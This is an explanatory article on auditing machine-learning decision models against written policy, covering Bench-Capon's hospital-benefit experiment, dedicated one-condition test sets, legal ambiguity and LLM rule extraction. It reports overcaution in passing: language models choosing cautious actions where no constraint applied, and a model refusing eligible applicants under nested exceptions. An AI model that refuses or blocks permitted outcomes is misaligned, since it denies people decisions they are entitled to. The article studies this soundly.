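# Extracting the rules a trained model applies and checking them against written policy

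## How a model can be accurate without following the policy

Public agencies, banks and online platforms decide many cases by applying written rules to facts, and machine-learning models now do part of this work. In the United States, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that uses AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. For a conventional program, a programmer who has read the law writes the rules into the code. The developers of a trained model instead collect past cases with their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those outcomes. The model then decides cases in a way that nobody wrote down, and a high score on test cases does not establish that this is the way the law prescribes.

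### The written policy and the effective rule

A structured task is a decision with a few possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, that follows from the facts of the case and requirements fixed in advance. The written policy is the text that sets those requirements, such as a statute, a caseworkers' manual, a lending policy or a content standard. Each requirement is called a condition. The reference decision is the decision that the policy requires in a given case.

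A model's effective rule is a description of the decisions it makes across all the cases it could be given, including cases nobody has tried. The model need not contain anything that looks like a rule. A divergence is a set of cases, such as all women aged 45 to 59 or all borrowers who rent their homes, in which the effective rule and the written policy give different decisions.

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model gives the reference decision. If D is the set of all cases on which model and policy disagree, then

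accuracy = 1 − P(D),

where P(D) is the probability that a case drawn for the test falls in D. Neither the number of possible cases in D nor the harm to the people concerned enters the formula. A model can be wrong about an entire class of claimants at almost no cost in accuracy, so long as few of them turn up in the test. And testers usually draw their cases from the same source as the training data, so a class that was rare in training is rare in the test as well. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that works on the data used to build and test a model but fails under new conditions. As they point out, a test drawn from the training distribution cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule.

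Divergences fall into five kinds:

- An ignored condition: the policy sets a limit on savings, and the model pays claimants whatever they have saved.
- A shifted threshold: the policy pays a pension from 65, and the model pays it from 50.
- An added factor: the lending policy does not mention postcodes, and the model refuses applicants from some of them.
- A wrong interaction between factors: the policy sets different pension ages for men and women, and the model applies one age to everybody.
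- A missed exception: article 6:162 of the Dutch civil code treats the violation of a statutory duty as unlawful except where there is a ground of justification, and the model treats every violation as unlawful.

Ordinary defects in training data can produce any of these. Nusrat and Nusrat produced a shifted threshold by training small neural networks to screen radiotherapy requests using labels from an outdated rule. Under the current protocol, a request went to a physicist whenever the dose limit for the spinal cord was below the lowest achievable dose. Under the outdated rule, the limit had to be more than 3 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) below it. The networks learned the outdated rule accurately and got at least 99.9% of the cases between the two thresholds wrong.

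An added factor can come from how the data was assembled. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a widely used collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. All the real articles came from one news agency. Its name appeared in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones, so a model could score well by recognising the publisher. After Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, the F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the agency's house style remained in the text. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same classifiers ranked true and false statements barely better than chance.

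### The hospital-visit benefit

In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, ran an experiment that separates accuracy from adherence to the policy very cleanly. Neural networks were then in fashion in the field of AI and law, partly because they promised to do without an expert: given enough decided cases, the network would find the rule by itself. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, wanted to know whether the rule it found would be the right one. A real area of law would have made a poor test, since where nobody fully understands the rule, nobody can check the network's version of it. So he invented a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital, and gave it six conditions:

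1. Age: the claimant has reached pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. Contributions: the claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. Spouse: the claimant is married to the patient.
4. Absence: the claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. Capital: the claimant has no more than £3,000.
6. Distance: the hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

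*Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a later description of the data, ranks the conditions by how hard they should be to learn. The spouse and absence conditions, which each depend on a single yes-or-no fact, rank as the easiest, followed by the capital limit and then the contributions count. The age condition is harder because the threshold depends on the claimant's sex. The distance condition is the hardest because living 30 miles away counts for or against a claimant depending entirely on the type of patient, so neither distance nor patient type is informative without the other.

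A program generated the claims. In half of the 2,400 training cases, the claimant met all six conditions. In the other half, the program built 200 cases to fail on each condition, such as age or contributions, and filled in the remaining facts at random. Twelve inputs described the relevant facts, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether noise would spoil the result.

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks. A network of this type consists of layers of simple units, each of which passes a weighted combination of its inputs to the next layer, and training adjusts the weights. The three differed mainly in the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. On 2,000 new cases from the same generating program, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the one with two 98.90% and the one with three 98.75%, so each made between 15 and 25 mistakes.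 He remarked that such performance might be acceptable even in a legal application.

Then he tested single conditions. He took claimants who met every condition except possibly age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 even for very young claimants, and sex made no difference. The network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest accuracy, did respond to age, but both its age threshold and its interaction between age and sex were wrong. It granted the benefit far too early and put fifteen years between men and women instead of the policy's five. For distance and patient type, the output of all three networks stayed near 1, so the distance condition had no effect on their decisions.

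### Why four conditions were enough

A network can be accurate without following the policy because the failing claims usually failed on more than one condition. A claimant generated to fail on distance had random values for everything else, and so would usually fail another condition too. A network that did not use distance would still refuse such a claim because of the other condition.

Bench-Capon worked this out with a simplifying assumption, that a random claimant fails any given condition half the time. Suppose a network applies only the spouse condition and treats the rest as met. Of the 1,200 claims that ought to fail, it refuses the 200 built to fail on that condition, and also half of the remaining 1,000, because those claimants happen not to be married to the patient. That makes 700. With a second condition it refuses the 400 claims built for the two, and three quarters of the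 other 800, which makes 1,000. In general, a network that applies *k* of the six conditions wrongly grants

200 × (6 − *k*) ÷ 2^*k*

claims. It decides all 1,200 eligible claims correctly in any case, since a network that leaves conditions out never refuses anyone who meets all six. Bench-Capon stopped at four conditions; the last two rows below continue the sum.

| Conditions applied | Refused, built to fail on these | Refused through overlap | Wrongly granted | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
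|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 25 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 194 | 6 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Applying only four of the conditions gives 99.0% accuracy, almost exactly what the networks scored. The last two conditions together add one percentage point, so the networks had very little error left from which to learn them.

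One half is a rough figure, and it probably makes the partial rule look worse than it was. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and found the same pattern. Their paper, *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, lists the range of values for each fact. Within those ranges, 26 of the 32 possible contribution records fail the contributions condition, and about 70% of random claimants have too much capital. If the 1993 data were similar, a network that applied the contributions, spouse, absence and capital conditions perfectly but ignored the other two would wrongly grant about six claims in 2,400, for an accuracy of 99.8%.

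The overlap disappears if every ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. Bench-Capon ran the same three networks on such claims, and they scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. Two missing conditions can't fully explain scores this low. If half the claimants were eligible, as in the reconstruction by Steging and colleagues, a network that ignored two conditions but enforced the other four perfectly would still score 83%. The networks had hardly ever refused an eligible claimant on the first test, so most likely they also enforced some of the other four conditions loosely, and the overlap had hidden this as well.

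This can also happen with models other than neural networks. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes HeRo, a program that learns explicit, readable rules. HeRo reached high accuracy on the benefit data with a set of rules that left out contributions entirely.

### The same gap in recent models

Bench-Capon's overlap was partial and arose by accident from random generation, but Nusrat and Nusrat deliberately made it complete. One rule in their radiotherapy protocol concerned the dose to the jawbone, and another capped the dose at the hottest spot in the target. They trained four networks on 60,000 requests in which the jawbone rule never applied without the cap rule. In the test set, all four networks missed every request in which the jawbone rule applied alone, but caught every request in the other groups that needed a physicist. The networks also had an unintended flaw. They caught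 every request in the test set whose only fault was a missing anatomical structure, but passed about a quarter of such requests across the full range of possible inputs.

Large language models also reach correct answers for the wrong reason, sometimes by erring towards caution. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version, an unstated practical constraint settles the answer, such as a couch being too heavy to carry. In the other, a small edit (the couch becomes a lamp) removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in nearly every trial where the constraint applied, but it also chose the same cautious action in 18% of the trials where the constraint was gone, compared with 10% for human raters. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 92% of trials with the constraint and was overcautious in 31% of those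 without it. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so a test made only of questions where the constraint holds would have overstated their accuracy. These are common-sense constraints, not conditions in a written policy, but testers face the same difficulty with a policy, because a model can make a correct decision either by applying the condition or from a habit that happens to agree with it.

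### What retraining repaired

If overlap caused the trouble, removing it from the training data should help. Bench-Capon built a second training set, again with 1,200 eligible claimants. Each of its 1,200 ineligible claimants failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80% on this harder data. The other two networks learned it, and on new single-failure cases they scored 97.91% and 98.08%, up from 72.25% and 76.67%.

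Their effective rule had moved much closer to the policy. Men now qualified five years later than women, as they should, and the output rose steeply with age, where before it had been flat. But both thresholds were fifteen years too low, at 45 for women and 50 for men. The distance condition now had an effect, and for in-patients it was almost exactly right. For out-patients the change came too soon, so the network accepted both types of patient at 40 miles.

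The network scored 98% despite an error of fifteen years in the pension age because few test cases exposed the error. Claims built to fail on age make up a twelfth of the single-failure cases, and if ages are spread evenly, the network wrongly accepts about a quarter of those claims, or 2% of the test. A tester who reads only the total can therefore miss a large shift in one threshold, even when each ineligible claim fails only one condition. Bench-Capon found the shift by plotting the network's output against age.

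Retraining barely affected scores on the original test, even though it greatly changed the rules the networks effectively applied. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% both before and after retraining, and the one with two went from 98.90% to 99.00%.

The network's accuracy in use therefore depends heavily on which of the two data sets real claims resemble. Bench-Capon thought it plausible that people mostly apply for a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so refused claimants would tend to narrowly fail one or two conditions. In that case, a network trained on heavily overlapping failures would have an accuracy closer to 75% than 99% in use. He did not regard the argument as conclusive, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

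### Who could have seen the flaw

Inspecting the networks did not reveal the missing conditions. Bench-Capon could not tell from the raw weights that a claimant's sex mattered more than some of the 52 irrelevant inputs. He also trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as its input and the facts of the case as its outputs, so that a fact with no bearing on eligibility should come out near 0.5. Marriage to the patient came out at 0.995 and absence from the UK at 0.016, so both were clearly important. But two of the irrelevant inputs came out at 0.776 and 0.720, further from 0.5 than sex at 0.354. Distance (0.56) and patient type (0.409) were not among the twelve strongest factors. Anyone who treated those twelve factors as the policy would have included two irrelevant ones and omitted the distance condition.

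Bench-Capon had written the policy himself, so he noticed that age and distance were missing. He argued that without prior knowledge of the domain, nobody could have known that the four conditions the networks had found were incomplete. The remedy depended on the same knowledge, since nobody can construct a claimant who fails only the distance condition without knowing that the condition exists.

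## Turning the policy text into decisions that can be checked

Bench-Capon knew what his networks had missed because he had written the policy himself. The auditor of a real system starts from someone else's text and has to work out what it requires in each case before checking the model's decisions against it. An auditor who misreads the policy will report a divergence in a model that follows it.

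### From paragraphs to conditions

The auditor first collects every text that affects the decision, which may include more than the main policy. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program that applies the Korean rules for deciding whether a company is a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status with tax and procurement advantages. Those rules are spread across a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the transitional provisions attached to amendments. Bae compared the program's output with the status that listed companies had stated in their annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the two matched in 83–86% of reports before Bae added one of the transitional provisions to the program, and in 89–90% afterwards.

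Next, the auditor splits the text into conditions and sets aside whatever does not affect the outcome, such as paragraphs on who may approve a loan. For each condition, the auditor records the requirement, the circumstances in which it applies, its exceptions and its source paragraph.

The next step is to settle definitions and units. To apply a capital limit of £3,000 in a real statute, an auditor would need to know whose capital counts, whether it includes a house, and on which day to measure it. It can also be unclear which year a rule refers to. Until a 2024 amendment extended the period to five years, a Korean company that outgrew the SME limits kept its status for three years "from the year following the year in which the cause arose". The year in which the cause arose could mean the year in which the company's revenue passed the ceiling, or the later period in which it would otherwise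 lose the status. Among companies that the transitional provision never covered, the two readings gave different answers in 370 company-years (a company-year is one company in one year).

Exceptions need an order of precedence. Suppose a claimant qualifies if A holds, unless B holds, but C overrides B. The formal rule is

grant = A and (not B or C).

A reader who treats B and C as two separate grounds for refusal will write the rule as "A and not B and not C", which refuses every eligible claimant for whom C holds. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) identifies such chains of exceptions as a pattern that language models get wrong.

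### Three reference decisions

The auditor can now give each case one of three reference decisions. Take a benefit, and consider all the readings of its policy that a competent lawyer could defend:

- Granting is required if every defensible reading requires it.
- Granting is forbidden if every defensible reading forbids it.
- The case is discretionary if the readings conflict, or if the policy leaves the choice to the decision-maker.

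Only the required and forbidden cases can show that a model has departed from the policy. Classifying cases as discretionary therefore keeps auditors from reporting false violations, but an auditor who classifies too many this way will miss real divergences.

A case with a missing fact belongs in none of the three groups. If a claimant's age is missing, for example, the policy may still fully determine the answer once the age is known.

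### One clause and two readings

In 2015 Korea replaced its old SME tests, which used employee numbers and capital, with ceilings on revenue. Under paragraph 1 of a transitional article, companies that had been SMEs under the old tests kept the status until 31 March 2018. Under paragraph 2, these companies "shall not be deemed SMEs under Article 2(3) of the Act". Article 2(3) provides the ordinary grace period, which then lasted three years.

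Take a company that was an SME under the old tests and has been above the new ceilings ever since. Its status on a date *t* is

SME(*t*) = Transitional(*t*) or Grace(*t*),

where Transitional(*t*) is true up to 31 March 2018 and false afterwards. Everything then turns on Grace(*t*), and paragraph 2 has two defensible readings:

- Reading (a): the company cannot use the grace period while the transitional status lasts, but receives it afterwards. Grace(*t*) is true from 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2021.
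- Reading (b): the company never receives the grace period. Grace(*t*) is always false.

| Date of decision | Reading (a) | Reading (b) | Reference decision on SME status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | SME | SME | Required |
| March 2019 | SME | Not an SME | Discretionary |
| May 2021 | Not an SME | Not an SME | Forbidden |

Bae favours reading (b) because paragraph 2 contains no words such as "while it is deemed an SME", and because reading (a) would extend the protection from a little over three years to more than six. However, paragraph 2 still has a purpose under reading (a), since it stops the grace period from running at the same time as the transitional status. A practising lawyer who reviewed the question also preferred (b), but recommended presenting both readings. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question.

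The two readings give different answers in 189 company-years. The companies' own reports matched (b) in 130 of them and (a) in 59. This is some evidence of how companies understood the clause, but many of the reports that matched (a) had repeated the sentence from previous years, and the split was close until Bae corrected errors in the data. Over all 10,901 company-years, the program matched 89.1% of reports under (b) and 88.5% under (a), but the choice of reading decides the company's status in each of the 189 cases. An auditor who finds a model granting the status in March 2019 can report which reading the model follows, but has no good basis for calling it a breach.

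### Open texture

An auditor can write down the two readings of the Korean clause, but a term such as "reasonable" has no short list of readings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this property open texture. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts his view that a term has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", in which the text does not settle how it applies. The standard example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) mentions a doubtful case, a military truck that somebody wants to mount there as a memorial. Past decisions narrow the doubt, so an auditor should treat them as part of the written policy where they bind the decision-maker.

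Legislators often choose vague terms on purpose. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), words like "fair" and "unconscionable" give courts discretion to judge case by case. Replacing "reasonable" with a number would make the audit easier, but the auditor would then be testing the model against a different policy from the one enacted.

A formal rule can include an open-textured term without treating it as precise. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a program for criminal law in which the difference between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. The law has no objective scale for this, so the program tries several levels of adherence and returns an answer for each. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, rules out some of the levels. If all the remaining levels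 lead to the same offence, the case has a fixed reference decision; otherwise, it is discretionary.

### What disagreement among annotators means for an audit

To find out where the settled core ends, an auditor can give the same cases to several people and see where they part ways. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turned this into a score. They ask each rater whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers yes and no counts as 1, one who answers no and yes counts as 0, and one who gives the same answer to both questions counts as ½. If *x* is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

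*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*),

which runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. It also reaches 1 if every rater is individually undecided, which is sensible, since a policy that no reader can apply is no clearer than one that readers apply in opposite ways.

This limits what an audit can call a breach. Suppose 24 of 30 raters think that a policy permits a kind of case and six think that it prohibits it. Then *x* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.64. If the auditor uses the majority view as the reference decision, a model that decides such cases as a randomly chosen rater would is marked wrong 20% of the time. That error rate is not evidence that the model applies the policy worse than the raters do. Disagreement can come from carelessness as well as from the text, so the auditor should ask the raters for their reasons before moving a case into the discretionary group.

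Dong and colleagues tried the score on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 American adults rating each policy. Raters simulated by a language model ranked the policies in a similar order, but the correlation was only 0.48, so they are a poor substitute for people. Experts can disagree too. The lawyers who labelled German consumer contract clauses for *AGB-DE* (2024) disagreed about how to interpret laws and court rulings, often over vague legal terms. They then agreed on interpretations of those terms and decided to choose the more consumer-friendly answer when in doubt, for instance because courts had ruled differently. This made the labels consistent but did not settle the law, so a model that followed a less consumer-friendly ruling would be marked wrong.

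Policies for AI systems have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 56 rules taken from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five other language models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Some of this disagreement will be model error. But on the five most contested rules, it generally fell when the researchers told all the models how to interpret the text, for example narrowly or broadly, so part of it came from the wording.

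### How well language models do this step

Language models can now draft the formal rules, which saves a lot of work, but in 2024 they did this poorly. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that GPT-4o got none of the numerical limits for US food assistance and Medicaid right when it wasn't given the policy documents, and that its results were unreliable unless researchers gave it a template to fill in.

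Datla, Vurity and colleagues built a fuller pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (December 2025). It divides a document into passages and uses a language model to turn each obligation into a record with fields for scope, conditions, exceptions and required evidence. A second model checks the records and sends faulty ones back for repair. The researchers ran the pipeline on the EU AI Act, a US health privacy rule and two AI governance standards, and compared the results with rules that people had extracted. It produced a rule for 55% of the relevant passages in the EU AI Act and for 71–76% in the other three documents. The contents of the fields matched less well, with an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap may be harmless differences in wording. The human annotators also agreed less about whom a rule binds (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and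 0 is chance) than about whether a passage contains a rule (0.83).

Datla and colleagues report that the pipeline dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions and confused "may", "should" and "shall". These errors are serious for an audit. If a "may" becomes a "shall", for example, a discretionary case becomes a required one, and the auditor will find breaches that do not exist.

A formal rule can also resemble the correct rule and still produce wrong decisions. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to reproduce the decision models behind a Dutch government website for environmental permits. Even when Graus specified the inputs and outputs, the generated versions gave the official answer on only 51–53% of test inputs on average. One version, on wind turbine noise, had a structure very similar to the official model's but agreed with it on only 30%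 of inputs.

The newest evidence from a working institution comes from Erste Bank in Austria. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to extract rules from the bank's corporate lending principles and then check loan applications against them. Voboril ran the extraction five times on the principles' 90 numbered paragraphs, and each run produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical.

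Voboril then took the 36 rules that had appeared in at least three runs and applied them to 11 real applications. These contained 13 known "policy exceptions", the bank's term for departures from its principles that staff must document. The checker caught 11 of them. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned it. In the other, it could not determine whether the loan covenants at the end of the document belonged to the new loan or an old one. The checker also found real problems that reviewers had overlooked. It raised false alarms too, but how often is unknown because nobody classified all 396 rule checks by hand.

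The consistency of the five runs is encouraging, but it does not establish that the rules are correct, because the same model with the same instructions can misread a paragraph in the same way five times. The count of 33 out of 37 measures whether a rule appeared, so it cannot reveal a requirement that every run left out. The system discarded a paragraph if it found no corresponding information in any sample application, so a requirement that account managers habitually ignored might never have become a rule.

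Agreement with the auditor's own reading is not enough either. When Bae gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the right provisions, the programs it wrote matched Bae's own program on 98.9% of company-years but matched the companies' reports on only 89.0%. Much of the gap probably comes from facts that Bae's program leaves out, such as who owns the company, but a test against that program alone would not have revealed the gap. Comparing independently generated versions with each other can be more informative. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) used a logic solver to find cases where such versions disagree, and traced some of the disagreements to real controversies among legal commentators.

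The best results come from precise texts with worked examples. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then repair the programs using completed tax returns with a known value in every box. GPT-6's programs for the 2025 forms computed 95% of a separate set of returns correctly before repair and 100% afterwards. Those returns exercised about 73% of the programs' branches, so errors could remain in the rest. Han and colleagues also compared 50 individual calculations by Claude Opus 5.5 with human-written reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the seven differences were the model's mistakes. The seventh was an error in the reference, which gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the tax instructions specified $200,000.

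## Testing one condition at a time

An auditor who has a reference decision for every case can invent claimants that ordinary test data lacks, such as a man who meets every condition of the hospital-visit benefit except age. If the model grants his claim, it has failed to apply the age condition. Steging and colleagues call a collection of such cases a dedicated test set and compare it to a unit test, which checks one component of a program against known answers. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any model an auditor can query.

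### Building a dedicated test set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a condition and list the facts it depends on. For the pension age, these are age and sex.
2. Give all other facts values that satisfy the other conditions. Draw these values at random from the permitted ones, so that the result does not depend on one particular claimant.
3. Run the chosen facts through their ranges, in every combination.
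4. Plot the share of claims that the model grants against the fact that varies, and compare the plot with the reference decisions.

For a correct model, the plot against age has one step for each sex, at the pension age. A flat line near 1 means the model does not use the condition, and a step in the wrong place means the threshold is shifted. If the lines for men and women coincide, the model has not learned the interaction between age and sex. A gradual slope is harder to interpret, because the model's output may change gradually around a fixed threshold, or the threshold may depend on one of the facts drawn at random. The auditor has to look at individual cases to find out which.

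Satisfying everything else works here because a claimant must meet all six conditions. In a policy with alternatives it would hide the condition under test. Under Dutch law an act can be unlawful because it violates a right, a statutory duty or unwritten law, so a test of whether the model recognises violations of rights needs acts that violate neither of the others. Exceptions need similar care. In the rule "grant = A and (not B or C)", C makes a difference only when A and B both hold. If *f* is the written policy, the general requirement is

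*f*(condition met, other facts) ≠ *f*(condition not met, same other facts).

Chains of exceptions should have their own test sets, because a model can apply simple conditions perfectly and still fail on these chains. *Confidently Wrong*, from a company that builds a rule engine for eligibility decisions, reports a March 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 43 cases correctly under a UK immigration requirement with several alternative routes. The model decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented spacecraft-certification law with exceptions three levels deep, and refused eligible applicants in the other seven.

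The spacing of the test values also matters. Steging and colleagues, like Bench-Capon, tested ages in multiples of five. A model that classed women as eligible from age 56 would pass such a test because its decisions at 55 and 60 would be correct. Single-year steps around the threshold would catch this error, and wide steps elsewhere would keep the number of tests small.

The test should also include the threshold value itself, partly to check the auditor's formal rule. Steging and colleagues describe a benefit that allows claimants capital "not amounting to more than £3,000", but their formula refuses a claimant with exactly £3,000. This hardly matters in their data, where capital can be any whole number of pounds up to 10,000. But an auditor who used that formula to test a real model at exactly £3,000 would report a divergence that does not exist.

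### The benefit experiment with more data

Bench-Capon had only 2,400 training claims and the software of 1993. Steging and colleagues trained networks of the same three depths on 50,000 claims to see whether the networks would learn the age and distance conditions with more data. They repeated the whole process of generating data, training and testing 50 times and averaged the results. One dedicated set varied age and sex, and another varied patient type and distance. In the table, "ordinary" claims allow an ineligible claimant to fail several conditions at once, and the ranges cover the three depths.

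| Test set | Trained on ordinary claims | Trained on single-failure claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 99.8% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Single-failure claims | 81.0–83.5% | 97.5–98.5% |
| Age and sex | 60.2–65.0% | 96.7–98.5% |
| Patient type and distance | 64.2–66.5% | 95.7–97.2% |

The scores on the dedicated sets are worse than they look, because a model that granted every claim would score 42.5% on the age set and 50% on the distance set, the shares of eligible claimants. If the networks trained on ordinary claims granted every eligible claim, they refused only 31–39% of the claimants below pension age and 28–33% of those at the wrong distance. More data helped a little. Networks trained on only 2,400 ordinary claims scored 50–53% on the age set and 50% on the distance set, so they had learned nothing about distance.

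Training on single-failure claims raised the other three scores a lot but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary claims. With only 2,400 training claims, the drop was larger, from about 99% to 94–96%. A developer who compared the networks only on ordinary claims would have chosen the ones that largely ignored the distance condition.

The thresholds also improved. After training on 50,000 single-failure claims, the average output of 50 networks changed at age 60 for women and 65 for men, whereas the thresholds in Bench-Capon's retrained network had been fifteen years too low. A single network could still have the wrong thresholds, so the auditor of a deployed system should plot the output of that specific model.

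Steging and colleagues also checked whether these networks could learn the two difficult conditions at all. They removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant inputs, and trained on ordinary claims again. The networks scored at least 99.7% on the age set and 97.7% on the distance set. This fits the explanation that overlap caused the difficulty. With only two conditions left, a network that ignores one of them makes too many mistakes to score well.

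### Reading a score beside its base rate

Steging and colleagues then used a real law, the Dutch rules on when somebody must repair damage they have caused. Their version has ten yes-or-no facts, which make 1,024 possible cases, and a duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possible ones, scored 98–99% on ordinary test cases.

One dedicated set tested unlawfulness by varying the violations and the ground of justification. Another tested imputability (whether the law can attribute the act to the person) by varying the three grounds for attribution.

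| Dedicated set | Cases | Score for always finding a duty | Networks' score | Implied errors where no duty exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawfulness | 168 | 66.7% | 92.8–95.7% | 13–22% |
| Imputability | 128 | 87.5% | 91.2–94.4% | 45–70% |

The last column assumes that the networks made all their mistakes in cases without a duty, which is roughly what Steging and colleagues report. Under that assumption,

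error rate where no duty exists = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − base rate),

where the base rate is the share of cases with a duty. For the weakest network on imputability this gives 0.088 ÷ 0.125, or 70%. The two sets produced similar accuracies, but the networks handled unlawfulness fairly well and got around half or more of the non-imputable acts wrong. (The paper also reports average outputs, but these do not fit the accuracies. An average of 0.018 for lawful acts, for example, is far too low for a network that gets a fifth of them wrong.) An auditor can avoid the problem by building sets with equal numbers of required and forbidden cases, or by reporting the error rate for each.

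Two conditions in the Dutch rules also depend on the same fact. Violating a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, but it creates a duty to repair only if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of damage. Every case in the unlawfulness set that includes a statutory violation must therefore specify that the statute had this purpose. This excludes a quarter of the combinations, and only a separate set can show whether a model mishandles the purpose requirement.

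Base rates matter just as much for language models. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 54% correctly, while always answering "yes" would have scored 52%. In a harder version with branching accusations, always answering "no" would have scored 91%. The results are old, but the generator's design is still useful because it draws new names and statements for every puzzle, so a model cannot do well by remembering published answers. An auditor can generate new claimants for each audit in the same way.

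### Counterfactual pairs

A dedicated set of cases is easy to generate when each case is a row of facts. When a case is a letter or a complaint, an auditor can take a real one and change a single fact. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair. The model's decision should change if the policy makes that fact decisive and stay the same if the policy gives it no role.

The auditor takes the decisive facts from the policy and chooses irrelevant ones, such as a postcode or writing style, that they suspect affect the model's decisions. For both kinds of fact, the auditor should write down the reference decision for both versions before running the model. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical image models, edits the reasoning given to a model and scores whether the answer changed to the one the edit implies. Counting every change would give the model too much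 credit, since a model that answered at random would also change its answer often.

The edited case must remain plausible. The age sweeps on the hospital-visit benefit included five-year-olds with a spouse and four years of contributions. A small neural network processes such a claim like any other, but a language model may treat it as a data-entry error and refuse it for that reason. Changing one fact can also require changing others. If an auditor lowers a claimant's age from 66 to 58, they must also change the date of birth and a sentence about having drawn a pension for a year. The edit should include every change the new fact requires and no others.

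Language models now write many of these edits, and they often change too much. *Position, Not Provenance* accepts an edit only if the model that wrote it reports exactly one changed clinical detail, which is a weak check because the model is checking its own work. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people judged that 90.2% of machine-made edits had the intended effect on a paper's soundness and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal.

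In November, Priest (2026) also tested the checkers in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote US consumer finance complaints in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a model that returns probabilities instead of text) then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money for each version. Writing style is not a valid reason to change the remedy, so every version of a complaint should have received the same decision.

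Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 checked a sample of the rewrites against the originals without seeing the decisions. They had flagged 99% and 98% of edits in which Priest had deliberately changed the facts. Among the style rewrites, Claude flagged a material change in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. They mostly flagged different rewrites, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.16. The deliberate edits were large, such as adding a documented bank error with a financial loss, so catching them is weak evidence that the models would catch subtler changes, and the true share of faulty rewrites is unknown.

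Priest checked whether the suspect rewrites affected the result. Among the 40 complaints in the check, GPT-4o-mini gave two versions of the same complaint different decisions about money 5.0% of the time. The figure was 4.7% after excluding versions that either checker had flagged or whose dollar amounts differed. Changed facts therefore probably explain little of the disagreement.

### Separating an effect from noise

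Even a perfect edit can appear to have an effect when it has none, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Priest measured this with the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* over the three remedies,

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Jev's average distances were:

- 0.021 when it scored the same text twice
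- 0.058 when the same remedies appeared in reverse order
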